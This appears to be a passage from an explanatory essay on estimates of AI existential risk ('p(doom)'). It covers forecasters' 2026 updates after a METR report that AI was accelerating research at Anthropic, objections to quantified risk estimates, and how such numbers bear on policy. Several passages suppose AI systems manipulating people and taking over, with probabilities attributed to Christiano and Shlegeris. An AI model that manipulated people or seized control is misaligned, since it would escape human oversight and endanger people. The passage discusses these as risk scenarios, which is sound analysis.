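They found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both think human extinction is unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they differ on how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects everyone to have an AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AIs, much as a spam filter blocks unwanted email. Yampolskiy compares keeping a superintelligence safe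 forever to building a perpetual motion machine.

If this is right, evidence should be able to change minds about extinction more easily than in some other arguments about AI. Definitions and values mattered much more when guests argued about whether an AI companion could be a real friend, for example, and an experiment can't settle those. But the study covers only what people said on one podcast, and in 76% of cases the models had to supply at least one premise that the speaker had left unsaid. Human coders checked the results for a sample of thirty speakers.

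Agreement about causes and forecasts may also take a long time to affect p(doom), because part of the dispute is about when a catastrophe would happen. Ezra Karger, an economist who worked on the collaboration, said in 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics see a real chance of an AI catastrophe in the next thousand years. Such a sceptic could accept every doomer claim about how an AI might take over and still give a tiny probability for this century. Evidence of a lasting obstacle would hardly change that estimate, because the sceptic already expects a long wait.

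### What moved people in November

METR's report that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, probably mostly because of AI, led several prominent forecasters to revise their forecasts within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. They are part of the group that wrote *AI 2027*, and less than three months earlier even their most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance by November.

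Daniel Kokotajlo made that forecast, and had also given a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. The group roughly defines this as the point when a company would rather sack all its human researchers than lose its AI ones. Every member now thinks it will probably happen in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development.

One of their methods kept their old model but discarded every simulated future in which AI wasn't yet speeding up progress by 1.7 times. AI replaced human researchers by February 2027 in half of the remaining futures. This is a legitimate way to update, but it depends heavily on the model being right about rare cases. If fewer than 4% of a model's futures match what happened, the model may be wrong, and the few that match may do so for the wrong reasons. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

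Others also changed their estimates. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Ryan Greenblatt called the report a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years, much more important than the attack on Hugging Face. She works at METR but not on this project, and hadn't seen the evidence that Anthropic removed.

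She thinks a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. AI's abilities depend on both software and the computing power used for training. If that computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computers for experiments matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of that improvement, or four to nine times. She then allows for ideas getting harder to find and settles on about ten times, close to what Anthropic's staff reported. But Greenblatt's formula implies only about 3.5 times before such an allowance, so her figure depends a lot on the assumptions.

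Several people have given new estimates since the report.

| Forecaster | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | Before 2028 | 35% to 65% |
| Shlegeris | Companies build superintelligence | One year | About 33% |
| Christiano | AI takes over | One year | 10% |
| Christiano | AI takes over, if AI companies fail to take proactive steps | Three years | Near 50% |

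Christiano's two figures come from EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026). He has separately given a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slows development. If a takeover would need superintelligence, a 10% chance of takeover in the same year implies about a 30% chance that a superintelligence built that year would take over by the end of it. Shlegeris thinks that if companies build a superintelligence, it will probably take over.

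### How much the report should have moved them

A person who had already expected AI to speed up research this much had no reason to change their p(doom) much. Zvi thinks a lot of the updates are people correcting earlier mistakes, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying similar things about themselves for months. He is partly right, because in the worked example a success raises p(doom) more when the person had thought that success less likely. But hearing a company's claim from an outsider who has seen its data is also new evidence, so even people who had listened to the companies could reasonably update somewhat.

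Some evidence pointed the other way. The philosopher Toby Ord observes that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Once he allows for that, Anthropic's scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast. Shlegeris replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the only part of its reasoning that Anthropic hadn't removed. Both could be right, but outsiders can check only Ord's argument.

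Later in November, OpenAI published richer data about itself. On a measure similar to METR's, its models' progress had sped up only slightly, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Its researchers still found AI very valuable, and many employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show that the tasks AI can manage in real work are much shorter than the benchmarks suggest. He says that between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's AI could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict.

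So a forecaster who changed their probability a lot because of the evidence from Anthropic should have reversed part of that change after the evidence from OpenAI. How much to reverse depends on whether the companies really differ. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or it may be using AI better than they do, in ways they could soon copy.

The worried forecasters are also not independent sources, because they were mostly reacting to the same report, whose best evidence they couldn't see. Mother Jones describes the people who fear existential risk as a small world, and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. It also reports that one of METR's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. This doesn't make their conclusions wrong, but ten people who have read the same document and talked to one another provide much less evidence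 than ten who investigated separately.

The report doesn't fit the worked example well, because it said little about whether AI will become good at discovery. But AI that speeds up research by assisting people matters even if the obstacle lasts, and the more it can speed up research this way, the less its failures at discovery should reassure anyone. Suppose the report leads the woman in the example to raise the chance of doom if *L* is true from 6% to 10%. Her p(doom) then rises from 15.8% to 17.0%, and a failed discovery test lowers it by 1.6 points instead of 2.3.

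### Whether to use such numbers at all

In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because thousands of houses burn down every year. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, and no tested theory for calculating the chance of one. The worked example gives its answers to a tenth of a percentage point, but the 6% and the 20% are still guesses, with no better basis than the numbers of anyone who disagrees. Governments also have to justify their rules to people who don't share their guesses.

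Cotra has more sympathy for this objection than most people who share her worries. She compares science with a court, which excludes rumours about a defendant even when they are useful evidence. Strict rules make both slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and she estimates that scientists took about another eighty years to come close to a consensus. But the rules also help people with different starting beliefs reach agreement, and they protect against bias. If governments relaxed the rules, she thinks vaccine bans and other crackpot policies would be more likely to follow than careful AI regulation.

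Her difficulty is that we may not have eighty years with AI. She says these conservative norms "have a serious chance of getting us killed". AI tools may also change before researchers can measure their effects properly. A randomised trial by METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 made software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to study the tools of late 2025, the experiment broke down because developers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid having to do their usual tasks without AI.

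She still hopes that researchers can agree on enough in time to justify serious technical standards, partly because evidence arrives quickly. This is a better answer to Narayanan and Kapoor than defending anyone's p(doom), since it doesn't require governments to accept a speculative number. But she doesn't say how likely such agreement is, and what happened in November isn't encouraging. The most important evidence about one company was confidential, and what other companies published suggested a different conclusion.

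The calculation is useful even for someone who distrusts every number in it. To do it, she has to estimate how dangerous AI would be if the obstacle lasted, which people who find AI's failures comforting often leave out. It also helps two people see whether they disagree about *L*, the test or the conditional risks. It is much less useful for deciding whether the probability should be 14% or 16%.

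### When a new probability would change a decision

A two-point change in p(doom) matters more the closer it brings someone to changing what they do. Suppose a government could require independent inspections of AI companies, which would remove a tenth of whatever risk there is, and it thinks the inspections would be worth their cost if they reduced p(doom) by at least 0.2 points. The inspections are then worth requiring if p(doom) is at least 2%. Every figure in the worked example is well above 2%, so no discovery test should affect the decision.

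Now suppose the government is considering a long halt to AI development. The halt would remove half the risk, but it would also delay medicines and leave people poorer, so the government would accept it only if it reduced p(doom) by at least 7 percentage points. That requires a p(doom) of at least 14%. The government should therefore order the halt at 15.8%, but not at 13.5%, the probability after one failed test.

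It would be foolish to let one test decide something so important, though. If the government had started with a 45% chance of *L* instead of 30%, its p(doom) would have been 13.7%, and it would have rejected the halt before seeing any test. A modest change in its initial guess would have had as much effect as the test. It makes more sense to look for better evidence, or for a reversible measure, than to argue about whether the true probability is above or below 14%. But waiting for evidence is risky if the danger might arrive first.

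Evidence can also change which precaution is best while barely changing p(doom). In the version of the example where late breakthroughs are more dangerous, a failed test raised p(doom) by less than one percentage point, but it made the danger more likely to come from a new method. A government that believed this should spend relatively less on watching today's language models and more on finding out who is working on their replacement.

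Companies have mostly tied their promises to measurements instead of p(doom). Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI would speed up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains that by then, the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. People can check whether the company has reached the threshold without agreeing on the chance of extinction.

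But people can still disagree about the measurement. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR analysed the company's private numbers and got 1.97. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and according to a later filing, it had crossed it. The company hadn't announced a response, only that it was evaluating the implications.
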